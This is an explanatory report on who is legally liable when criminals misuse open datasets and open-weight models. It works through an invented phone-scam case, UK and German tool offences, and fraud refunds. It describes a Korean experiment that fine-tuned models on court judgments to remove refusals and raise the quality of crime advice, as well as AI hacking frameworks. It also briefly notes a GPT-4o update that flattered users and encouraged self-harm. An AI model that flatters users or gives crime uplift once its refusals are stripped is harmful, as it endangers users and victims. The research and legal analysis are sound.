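# Who is legally responsible when criminals misuse released research datasets and AI models

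## Released datasets and models, and the law that could apply to them

Researchers and companies regularly publish datasets, computer code and finished models that other people use to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of these are free for anyone to download. Most people who download them have lawful aims, but some use them for fraud or hacking. The criminal is the obvious person to punish, but victims and prosecutors may also pursue the publisher. Whether the publisher is legally responsible for the harm depends on several bodies of law, most of them older than the technology.

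In this report, an artifact is a released dataset, model or piece of code. The releaser is the person or organization that first publishes it for others to download.

### What a release contains

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces or court judgments with the names blacked out. Researchers publish datasets so that others can check their results, compare methods on the same data and build new datasets without starting from scratch. Careful researchers include a description of where the data came from and what uses it suits. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard form for these descriptions, acknowledges that dataset creators generally cannot anticipate every use or misuse.

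A program trains a model by working through many examples and adjusting a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs are close to what the developer wants. Anyone with those numbers and fairly ordinary software to run them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. The difference matters wherever a statute exempts open-source releases.

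Released datasets and models are files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the company's two open-weight models at 60.8 and 12.8 GiB. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Microsoft's *model monday* lists Meta's Muse Spark Open at 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the larger OpenAI model, and few people could run it at home.

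Users usually modify the models they obtain. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A person or company that modifies someone else's model in this way is a downstream developer. Some downstream developers adapt models to minority languages or to drafting legal documents. Others train a model to stop refusing to help with crime, then post the altered version on a host, a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub that stores and distributes what its users upload.

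The case for releasing model weights is strong. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so most universities and small firms could not work on one directly without open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patient records on site. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders can check a developer's claims and that some safety research needs the weights themselves. Several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has a stake in open release, but critics seldom dispute these benefits.

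### Why nobody can take a release back

ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported that Microsoft released a small image generator in July 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits anyone to copy and redistribute the files. Microsoft removed it from Hugging Face around the end of the month. M-vdBerg, a user of the site, then posted an unmodified copy downloaded before the removal (*Mage-Flow*). Earlier, in April 2024, Microsoft researchers deleted the language model WizardLM 2 a few hours after release because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already uploaded copies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

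Datasets can also stay in use after their creators withdraw them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan tracked two collections of images of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, whose creators withdrew them in April 2019 amid criticism of how they had gathered the pictures. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, mostly through derivatives (new datasets or models that other people had made from the originals). Licences did little to limit how the data was used. MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but only 3 of 21 online repositories offering models trained on it repeated that limit.

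The *International AI Safety Report* considers a host's removal of a dataset or model a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though determined ones can still find a copy.

A company that offers a model only through its own servers keeps the weights. It can check who its customers are, watch for abuse, close an account or change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two contrasting examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

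Some models are available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, its web service, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented criminal allegations about her. Her office objected in a letter, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), that the withdrawal did nothing about the weights, which developers had already built into hundreds of applications. The letter is a complainant's account, but it is plainly right on this point.

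Tse and colleagues note that the fine-tuning services companies offer can override safeguards even in hosted models. But a company hosting a model decides every day to keep serving its users, while the releaser of an open-weight model decides once, when publishing it. A court judging that releaser will therefore look mainly at what they knew and did up to the day of publication.

### Criminal law

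An AI model cannot be a defendant, so any case must be brought against a person or an organisation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law treats AI systems as objects that can cause harm, much as it treats dogs.

In criminal law the state prosecutes, and the penalty is prison or a fine. A conviction normally requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American legislatures, states both requirements most clearly. It is not itself law, but many states have adopted all or part of it. New Jersey's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows its wording closely.

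Uploading a file is an act, but leaving it online after a warning is less straightforward, because under the Code a failure to act counts only if the offence expressly covers it or the law imposes a duty to act. Possession also counts as an act, provided the possessor knowingly obtained the thing or knew they had it for long enough to get rid of it. This matters for tool offences, which are the crimes of making, supplying or holding something meant for use in another crime.

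The Code distinguishes four states of mind, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* ranks them by blame in the same order. A roofer clearing old tiles could have any of the four.

| State of mind | What the prosecutor must show | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was the defendant's conscious object | Throws a tile at a rival in the street, meaning to injure him |
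| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that the result was practically certain | Tips a whole load onto a crowded pavement to save time, wishing nobody harm but knowing the tiles will hit someone |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Knows that people use the path below and throws tiles down without looking |
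| Negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care | Never notices that the path is public, though a sign at the gate says so |

The prosecutor has to prove the required state of mind for every material element of the offence, and that state of mind may differ between elements. If a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. Not knowing that the conduct was illegal is generally no excuse.

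The harm that results from a release is usually a crime that someone else commits. A person who publishes a scam model hoping that gangs will use it has the most culpable state of mind, but few releasers come close to that. A harder case is a laboratory that is fairly sure, given millions of downloads, that someone will use its model to cheat people, but has no idea who or when. Whether that general awareness is enough depends on the offence. Where the offence requires an "unjustifiable" risk, the laboratory can also argue that the benefits of the release made the risk worth running.

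Other countries distinguish intent from recklessness differently. German law, for example, treats a person as acting intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it, which includes some of what the Code calls recklessness.

### Civil law

Civil law compensates victims. The injured person sues, and the usual remedy is money. Three kinds of claim matter most for a release.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. The civil test is easier to meet than the test for criminal negligence, the lowest level of criminal fault, because ordinary carelessness is enough, whereas the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

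Under strict liability, someone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with explosives may have to pay for the damage however careful they were, because they chose to create an unusual danger. The claimant still has to prove that the danger caused the harm.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. It is often strict, meaning the victim must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was at fault. In design cases, though, American courts often ask whether the maker's choices were reasonable. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces the American cases from a defective car wheel in 1916 to a recent decision that treated an entire AI chatbot as a product. Extending product liability to free files on a public website would go further than that decision, and is contested.

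Criminal and civil cases also have different standards of proof. A criminal court must be sure of guilt, traditionally expressed in England as "beyond reasonable doubt". A civil court in England or the United States normally has to find only that the claim is more likely true than not. Many civil courts in continental Europe apply a more demanding standard, under which the judge must be convinced that the claim is true. In common-law countries, the same evidence can therefore fail in a prosecution but succeed in a lawsuit.

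### Three kinds of liability gap

Any of these routes to liability can fail. A liability gap is a harm for which no rule makes the releaser liable, or for which such a rule exists but nobody can prove what it requires or enforce it.

In a *rule gap*, no rule covers the conduct. If a criminal code punishes people who supply password-cracking programs but does not cover collections of scam scripts, a prosecutor has no charge to bring against someone who published such a collection, however clear the facts. Some rule gaps are deliberate, as when legislatures choose not to restrict chemistry textbooks.

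In a *proof gap*, a rule covers the conduct, but the prosecutor or claimant cannot prove one of the rule's elements. Often they cannot link a particular artifact to a particular crime. Tse and colleagues observe that once a model's weights are released, developers can no longer trace misuse back to a source. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, before they cause harm.

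An *enforcement gap* exists when a case can be proved but the defendant is anonymous, abroad or penniless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that liability gives commercial actors reasons to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. An enforcement gap against the criminal is also the main reason people consider suing the releaser, since universities and companies can be found and have insurance.

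The distinction is practical, because a new statute can close a rule gap and will do nothing about an untraceable gang.

The width of the gaps is disputed. Hilbert argues that existing law is sufficient for most AI cases, because human choices shape every layer of a machine-learning system and courts can grade each participant by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He acknowledges four remaining problems: dividing responsibility among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, harms that appear only after deployment, and remedies too slow for the technology. The first is mostly a dispute among defendants, and arises only once somebody is liable. The second is a proof gap. Hilbert's argument applies only partly to open releases, because the cases he relies on mainly concern companies running their own services. In an open release, the last intention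 in the chain is a fraudster's, and the releaser can neither see it nor stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### The order of the questions

An invented case gives the questions something to work on: a gang uses a model, fine-tuned on a published dataset, in a phone scam that costs 40 people €8,000 each. A lawyer advising the people who released the dataset and the original model would ask:

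1. Who released, changed, hosted and used each artifact, and did it add anything to what the gang could have done without it?
2. Was publishing it a crime in itself?
3. If not, did the releaser become an accomplice to the gang's fraud?
4. Can the victims claim for a defective product?
5. Can they claim for carelessness or for a dangerous activity, although a criminal's deliberate act came in between and they lost only money?
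6. Does the data describe real people, who may have claims of their own?
7. Do free-speech rights or the immunities of hosting sites block a claim that would otherwise succeed?
8. Which country's law applies, how settled is it, and can anyone enforce a judgment across the border?
9. What could the releaser have done before publication, and what can they still do now?

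## Tracing a fraud back to the people who released its tools

Before a court can apply any legal test, somebody has to work out who did what. From here on, the facts come from the invented phone scam. A university lab publishes a dataset of fraud judgments with the names blacked out. A company releases an open-weight model for free. An unnamed person fine-tunes the model on the judgments and posts the result on a hosting site. A gang downloads the altered model and uses it in a phone scam that takes €8,000 each from 40 people, €320,000 in all.

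A lawyer would start by listing everyone who handled an artifact or the money.

| Party in the invented case | What they did | What they probably knew | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | Published the judgments | That the judgments describe how frauds work | Could have trimmed the data or limited access, but only before publication |
| Company | Released the model | That strangers would modify it, some of them to remove its refusals | Could have withheld the weights or tested them harder, but only before release |
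| Downstream developer | Combined the two and posted the result | How the altered model answers questions about crime | Could have kept the altered model private |
| Host | Stored and distributed the altered model | Little, unless the model's page advertised a criminal use or somebody complained | Could have removed the model, though copies might survive |
| Gang | Called the victims and took the money | Everything | The whole fraud |
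| Banks | Sent the victims' money and received it for the gang | Their customers' usual payments, and any warning signs on the gang's accounts | Could have questioned or delayed the transfers |

Some of these entries are guesses, and the one about the downstream developer's knowledge is the least certain. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and that they can make a model more dangerous without meaning to. The unnamed person in the invented case might belong to the gang, or might be a law student who wanted help reading fraud cases.

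Williams and colleagues also doubt that the original developer can predict every modification. That helps the company argue that it didn't foresee this particular model, but it helps much less in arguing that the company didn't foresee somebody removing the refusals, because people have been doing that to open-weight models for years.

### The Korean court judgments experiment

Uplift is the harm an artifact adds beyond what the criminal could have done without it. If the altered model gave the gang only what it could have found online in ten minutes, it is hard to blame the lab or the company for the €320,000, whatever they knew.

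The closest published experiment to the invented case comes from South Korea. In *On the Consideration of AI Openness*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested whether public court judgments, which the Korean government had already redacted, could turn ordinary open-weight models into advisers for criminals. They wrote 200 question-and-answer pairs based on judgments about many kinds of crime, and later 600 based on fraud judgments. Fine-tuning popular open-weight models on these pairs took the equivalent of about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers said they would not release the resulting models unless science required it.

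To score the second round, the researchers asked the models 100 questions about 45 types of crime and had the answers rated from 1 to 5 for informativeness. A 3 meant specific advice that anyone could find with a simple internet search, and a 4 meant details that the general public could not easily get. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every version of the models, and a lawyer rated the original and final versions of one of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.

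| Version of Qwen2 | GPT-4's average score | Lawyer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuned on a general question set, without the judgments | 3.90 | Not rated |
| Fine-tuned on the judgment pairs only | 4.78 | Not rated |
| Fine-tuned on both | 4.84 | 2.90 |

The two raters disagree about whether the final model's advice is better than what the public can look up, which matters most for uplift. GPT-4's scores place the advice well above that level, while the lawyer's scores place the average answer slightly below a web search.

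The lawyer's scores deserve more weight than GPT-4's. A lawyer can better judge whether detailed advice about fraud is real and hard to find, and Kim and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave fairly high marks even to some refusals. But only one lawyer scored the answers, and some answers may have scored above 3 even though the average was 2.90. A gang needs only a few good answers, and advice that a lawyer finds commonplace may be new to a first-time fraudster.

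On either set of scores, the size of the rise is a poor measure of uplift. The original Qwen2 scored low largely because it refused to answer, and a criminal it refused could use a search engine instead. The altered model should be compared with everything else the criminal could have used. By that comparison, the lawyer's scores put the average uplift at about zero. Measuring uplift properly would require comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Kim and colleagues rated text rather than observing people attempt fraud.

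### How much did the dataset add?

The general question set in the table, which someone else had already published, contains about 29,000 Korean questions and answers, some ethical and some not. None come from the judgments. Training on this set alone raised Qwen2's score from 1.56 to 3.90 on GPT-4's scale.

A lawyer for the university lab would cite that figure, because most of the rise happened without any judgments and adding them contributed only another 0.94. A lawyer for the victims would count the judgments first. They alone took the model from 1.56 to 4.78, a rise of 3.22, and the general set then added just 0.06. Both calculations are correct, because either dataset alone was enough to produce most of the rise. The judgments' share therefore depends on which dataset one counts first.

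The first round of the experiment supports the victims' case. In that round, the researchers used a much smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, and lawyers rated its answers to 16 questions. The general set left the informativeness score unchanged at 1.1, but adding the 200 judgment pairs raised it to 3.2. A plausible explanation is that the larger model had already learned a good deal about crime from its original training and only needed to stop refusing, whereas the smaller one had to get its facts from the judgments. Sixteen questions are too few to be confident of that.

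Before training on the judgments, Kim and colleagues rewrote them as answers to questions a criminal might ask, and that step contributed much of what made the data harmful. In the invented case, the lab's lawyer can also argue that the lab published only the raw judgments, so any rewriting was the downstream developer's work.

Later work has mostly assumed that such modifications are easy. Tse and colleagues (November 2026) treat it as established that malicious fine-tuning can make open-weight models dangerous, and warn that one altered copy can reach many users. They think the risk from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of computing power. A smaller model is enough for a phone-scam gang. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much more fraudsters steal when they use a fine-tuned model.

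The models that Kim and colleagues tested are also old now. Current open-weight models are far more capable, so an altered one would probably give better advice. It would also depend less on the lab's judgments, which makes the company's contribution look larger and the lab's smaller.

### From better advice to stolen money

Even a good measurement of uplift would not show which victims were cheated because of the model. Suppose that the gang in the invented case would have cheated 30 of the 40 people anyway, using a script of its own. The model's uplift is then ten victims and €80,000, but each of the 40 has only a one-in-four chance of being among those ten. A civil court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not would, on this evidence alone, have to reject all 40 claims.

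Now suppose that the gang could have cheated only 15 people without the model. The uplift is 25 victims, so the chance that any one of the 40 lost money because of the model is 62.5%. All 40 could succeed on causation, including the 15 who would have lost their money anyway. Some legal systems soften this all-or-nothing result in particular kinds of case. Where they do not, a victim needs evidence that the model accounts for more than half of the losses, and an average score for informativeness does not provide that evidence.

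### What investigators would find

The evidence in the invented case depends heavily on whether the police get hold of the gang's computer.

If they do, and the altered model is on it, an expert can compare its weights with those of the company's original. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the expert has a good chance of showing which model the file came from. Connecting it to the lab is harder. The person who posted the model may have named the dataset on its page. Otherwise the expert would have to show that the model can produce details found only in those judgments, and the lab could reply that anyone can get the same judgments from the courts.

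If a gang runs a model on its own computer and the police never find that computer, they have very little evidence of which model it used. No outside company has a log of the gang's prompts, and the wording of the scam will not identify the model either. Tse and colleagues explain that a hosted service can build watermarks into its output, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave them out or remove them.

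The host may have an email address and an IP address for whoever posted the altered model, and a court can often order the host to hand these over. But they may lead to a throwaway account in another country.

Even if investigators prove that the gang used the company's model, the company can still argue that another model would have done just as well. Kim and colleagues' results support this argument. They fine-tuned three open-weight models from different developers on the same data, and GPT-4 scored them at 4.44, 4.65 and 4.84. The gang may also have had several models on the same computer, with no record of which one wrote the script.

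But judges may well resist accepting the substitution argument without limit, because every releaser could then point to the others and none would ever be responsible. The argument is more persuasive for a company that released an ordinary model when many similar ones were available than for whoever released the first model able to do something new.

Last, the company and the lab can argue that the gang did not need a model, since the fraudsters in the Korean judgments carried out their frauds without one.

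### Evidence that criminals use open models

Attackers are already misusing open models, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illicitly sell access to companies' hosted models.

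The frameworks are programs that let an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. Their developers made them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points, so they are dual-use artifacts too. Artex is attracting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

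The NCSC says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It also says that the frameworks all contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the frameworks let attackers do more of what they could already do. According to the agency, the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run at scale.

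That distinction matters for anyone defending a releaser, because the argument that the criminal could have done this anyway may be true of any single attack but false of a thousand, which nobody would have had time to carry out without automation. In the invented case, the strength of this defense depends on what the gang used the model for. If the model only wrote the script, it probably helped little, since somebody still had to make the calls. If it held the conversations with the victims, the gang could have reached many more people than its members could have phoned themselves.

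The NCSC's evidence has limited value as proof against the publisher of an open-weight model. It concerns hacking, not phone scams. The passages Martin quotes do not separate attacks that used open models from attacks that used illicitly resold access to hosted ones, and they include no model names. The agency also believes that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, a view that a defendant would readily cite.

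Criminals were interested in open models before this wave of attacks. In 2023, sellers on underground forums advertised chatbots for criminals under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, a free model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. A 2023 paper by Falade, which Kim and colleagues cite, argued that such tools could help scammers find suitable victims. How much buyers stole with these chatbots is unknown. The advertisements are weak evidence that the products worked, much better evidence of what the sellers intended, and no evidence of what EleutherAI intended when it released GPT-J.

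### Who pays the victims in practice

A victim whose bank refunds the money has no need to prove any of this.

In the UK, banks and other payment firms must refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending a bank transfer. Under the rules set out in *APP fraud reimbursement protections*, by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), this has applied since 7 October 2024 to individuals, very small businesses and charities. The main terms are:

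- The maximum refund is £85,000, though a firm may choose to pay more. Somebody who loses more can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award up to £430,000.
- The firm may deduct up to £100, but not from a vulnerable customer.
- It should normally pay within five business days, or reach a decision within 35 if it needs more information.
- The victim should report the fraud within 13 months of the payment.
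- A firm can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. The second exception is hard to establish and does not apply to vulnerable customers.
- Only transfers between UK accounts count.

The £85,000 maximum still applied in late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Slides from the PSR (2024) give an outdated limit of £415,000, which the regulator cut before the scheme began. According to the same slides, the firm sending the money and the firm receiving it split the cost equally.

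If the 40 victims in the invented case had all used UK accounts and the gang had collected the money in UK accounts, each victim would normally lose at most £100, or £4,000 between them, because a loss of €8,000 is far below the scheme's limit. If the gang had told them to send the money abroad, the scheme would not cover them.

Exclusions like that one account for much of what victims still lose. An independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which the PSR reported in July 2026, put the reimbursement rate at 97% for claims within the scheme and 65% for all claims. Industry figures for the first half of 2026 are similar. Business Quarter reports that victims lost £316 million to APP fraud and got back £205.7 million, which leaves about £110 million unrecovered. The people and businesses who lost that money have the most reason to look for somebody else to sue.

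The rules may change. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027, but does not list the £85,000 limit as a topic. The banks want other companies to share the cost. Their trade body, UK Finance, traces 58% of APP fraud cases to online platforms and 16% to telecommunications networks, and has proposed that technology and telecoms businesses contribute to fraud prevention. The proposals that Business Quarter describes do not include publishers of AI models.

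Victims in the European Union have had weaker protection. EU law has long required banks to refund payments that the customer never authorised, but the victim of a phone scam has usually approved the transfer. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on rules that would require a bank to refund a customer deceived by someone posing as that bank. Under those rules, the victim in the invented case would get a refund if the caller claimed to be from the victim's bank, but probably not if the caller claimed to be a police officer. The rules would also have to apply on the day the victim paid.

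The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reports on a review that the Central Bank of Ireland published on 4 December 2026. The review put losses from APP scams at €74.8 million, more than 45% of all payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024. The central bank said firms must do more to stop victims being left out of pocket.

When a bank refunds a fraud victim, it takes on the loss, and it may be more likely than the victim to sue whoever released the tools. Few people would fund a lawsuit against a technology company over €8,000. A bank that has refunded many victims has a larger sum to recover, lawyers on staff, and records of enough frauds to notice when the same script is reused. National law determines whether the bank could take over its customers' claims against the lab or the company, and the bank would face the same problems of proof as its customers.

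## Is publishing the dataset or model itself a crime?

A tool offence lets the state punish whoever supplied a criminal's equipment, whether or not the criminal ever used it. Prosecutors therefore avoid most of the difficulties of tracing. In the invented case, they would not have to find the gang's computer or prove that any of the 40 victims lost money because of the altered model. They would still have to show that the artifact counts as a tool, that it serves one of the crimes the statute lists, and that the supplier had the required state of mind. An ordinary research release will usually fail at least one of those tests, but which one varies by country.

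### The treaties leave out fraud

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, is the model for many national laws on hacking tools. Countries that join it must create the offences it describes, but a prosecutor can't charge anyone under the treaty itself.

Article 6 covers devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offence under Articles 2 to 5, as well as passwords, access codes and similar data that open a computer system. Supplying either is an offence only if the supplier acts intentionally and "without right", and intends somebody to use the item for one of those offences. Distributing an item or making it available counts as supplying it, even for free.

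The word "primarily" in Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime protects most publishers. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime Explanatory Report* (2001) calls it a reasonable compromise and says it should usually exclude dual-use devices. Article 6 also makes an exception for people whose purpose is not to commit one of the listed offences, such as those doing authorised testing of a computer system.

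Articles 2 to 5 cover breaking into computers, intercepting data, tampering with data and disrupting systems. Computer-related fraud is in Article 8, according to the Council of Europe's list of articles, so the treaty does not require countries to punish people who supply tools for such fraud.

The same is true of the cybercrime convention that the United Nations adopted in December 2024. Its tool offence, in Article 11, covers tools for committing the crimes in Articles 7 to 10, which are the same four kinds of attack. Fraud is in Article 13. The tool offence in the European Union's Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, also leaves out fraud. A later EU law, Directive 2019/713 on payment fraud, partly fills the gap. It requires member states to punish people who distribute computer data or other means designed mainly for computer fraud, which it defines as fraud committed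 by interfering with a computer or its data. The gang in the invented case instead committed fraud by talking 40 people into sending money.

These instruments set a minimum, and some countries go further. Austria's tool offence expressly covers programs evidently made or adapted for computer fraud, according to JUSLINE, a legal database. The United Kingdom goes furthest of the countries compared here, with one offence for hacking tools and another for fraud tools of every kind.

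### British law on hacking tools

Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to make or supply an article intending someone to use it for hacking. It is also a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a model's weights or a dataset. The article doesn't have to be designed for crime, so dual-use tools are not exempt.

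Read literally, this could cover a great many releases. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that is downloaded three million times, and one downloader in 100,000 uses it to break into somebody's computer. Any particular downloader is very unlikely to be a hacker, but about 30 of them will be. The section doesn't make clear whether "article" means each copy or the model as a whole. The company almost certainly believes that the model as a whole is likely to be used for hacking, but doesn't believe this of any particular copy.

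Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, narrows the offence in practice. Prosecutors should consider whether people widely use the article for lawful purposes and whether the developer made it for crime. Both factors help a company that releases a general-purpose model. Prosecutors should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use the article, and whether it went to vetted security professionals or onto an open website. This last factor counts against any open release. The known convictions involve activities very different from research. Adam Mudd, for example, ran a paid service for knocking websites offline.

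Developers of AI hacking frameworks are more exposed to prosecution than ordinary model companies. After public reports that attackers were using Artex, anyone who kept offering it for download would struggle to deny that they believed hackers were likely to use it. A sincere wish to help defenders would not defeat a charge, but it might persuade a prosecutor not to bring one.

Section 3A does not apply to the phone scam in the invented case, because the gang did not break into or damage a computer.

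### British law on fraud tools

The *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) applies to articles for use in any fraud, including one committed entirely by telephone, and it too defines an article to include programs and data. The Act's explanatory notes give examples such as lists of other people's card details and draft letters for advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a fee to receive a larger sum that never arrives. A collection of phone-scam scripts is much like a collection of these letters, and a model that writes such scripts on request is fairly similar.

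Section 7, *Making or supplying articles for use in frauds*, requires a stricter state of mind than the hacking-tool offence. The supplier must know that the article is "designed or adapted" for use in fraud or intend somebody to use it that way. Believing that fraudsters are likely to use it is not enough. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two for supplying a hacking tool.

In the invented case, the university lab should not be criminally liable. It published the judgments for research, and a description of how a fraud worked is not designed for committing one. The company's defence is nearly as strong, because it released a general-purpose model.

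A prosecutor might still argue that the company released its model "intending" it to be used for fraud. English law allows a jury to infer intention when a defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain, and a company whose model has been downloaded millions of times could be virtually certain that somebody would use it to cheat people. The argument looks weak because Parliament passed the sections on fraud tools and hacking tools in the same year, but included the words "believing that it is likely" only in the section on hacking tools. A court that treated general foresight as intention would be adding something very like those words to the fraud offence.

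The downstream developer can't rely on any of this. Section 7 covers adapting an article, and fine-tuning a model clearly adapts it. If the developer trained the model to plan frauds, they knew what they had adapted it for. If they were a law student who wanted help reading cases, they adapted it for legal study, and its willingness to advise criminals was a side effect. The same file could fit both descriptions, so the verdict would depend on evidence about the developer.

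Possessing an article for use in fraud is a separate offence under section 6 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. NHS Shropshire, Telford and Wrekin's *Summary Of The Fraud Act* explains that the prosecutor must prove the defendant held the article for that purpose, but a general intention to commit fraud is enough. The planned fraud can be somebody else's, according to Solicitors Journal. The gang members commit this offence as soon as they download the model for the scam, but the lab does not commit it by keeping its own data.

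### The German Constitutional Court's decision on dual-use tools

Germany took the Budapest Convention's narrower approach, and its highest court then clarified how narrow that approach is. Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, which came into force in August 2007, covers passwords, security codes, and computer programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data. Other sections extend it to tools for data tampering and computer sabotage. The maximum sentence, originally one year, is now two years according to the English translation that juris publishes.

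Section 202c alarmed people in computer security, and three of them complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (BVerfG). One managed a company that breaks into clients' systems, with permission, to find weak points. The others were a computer science professor in Berlin and a Linux user. In BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear the complaints because it found that none of the three was at risk of punishment. Its reasoning has guided how section 202c is read since then.

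The court distinguished a program's purpose from its suitability. Even a program especially suited to hacking falls outside the offence unless somebody developed or modified it intending to commit one of the listed crimes. That intention must also show outwardly, either in how the program works or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools therefore fall outside the offence. The court said that a wider reading of the section would breach the constitutional rule that a criminal statute must define what it punishes.

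The professor's situation closely resembled that of someone releasing a dataset or model today. He put security tools on his home page for his students, and anyone could download them. One was nmap, which maps the machines on a network and is popular with hackers. He assumed that a few students used the tools illegally, and some had told him so. The court did not decide whether he had accepted that misuse in the sense German criminal law requires. It did not need to, because the tools were not criminal tools.

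Under this decision, a company that releases a general-purpose model commits no offence under section 202c, even if it expects some misuse. The lab faces even less legal risk under that section, because court judgments are neither programs nor passwords.

The court was much stricter about programs built for crime. The supplier's state of mind matters, and it is enough that they expect criminal use and accept it. The court agreed with the Justice Ministry that posting such a program freely on the internet suggests this state of mind, because the publisher can no longer tell who gets it. A downstream developer who trained a model to break into computers and posted it on a public host would find it hard to deny that they accepted criminal use.

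A developer might still argue that a file of weights is not a "computer program". Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2023), the German parliament's research service, describes a program as finished once at least its source code is stored in machine-readable form. Weights have no source code in the ordinary sense, and they do nothing until separate software runs them. The argument is serious because German courts may not extend a criminal statute by analogy, but it is weaker if the developer posts the weights together with a script that runs attacks. The research service thinks that people who work in computer security still face uncertainty, since courts must decide case by case which software is malicious.

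Section 263a(3) of the German Criminal Code covers fraud tools and carries up to three years in prison, but it applies only to computer fraud. That means influencing the result of a data-processing operation, for instance by using somebody's banking codes without permission. Deceiving a person into handing over money is ordinary fraud under section 263, which has no tool offence. So even if the downstream developer in the invented case built the model for phone scams and advertised it that way, posting it would not be a tool offence in Germany. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer helped the gang commit fraud, a separate charge with its own requirements. If the gang had tricked the victims out of their banking codes and made the transfers itself, section 263a(3) might apply to the model.

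### American law and the ten million passwords

The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking software. When it joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to punish the supply of programs for damaging data or disrupting systems. Its main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer by sending out a program. That describes launching a virus, which goes well beyond publishing its code.

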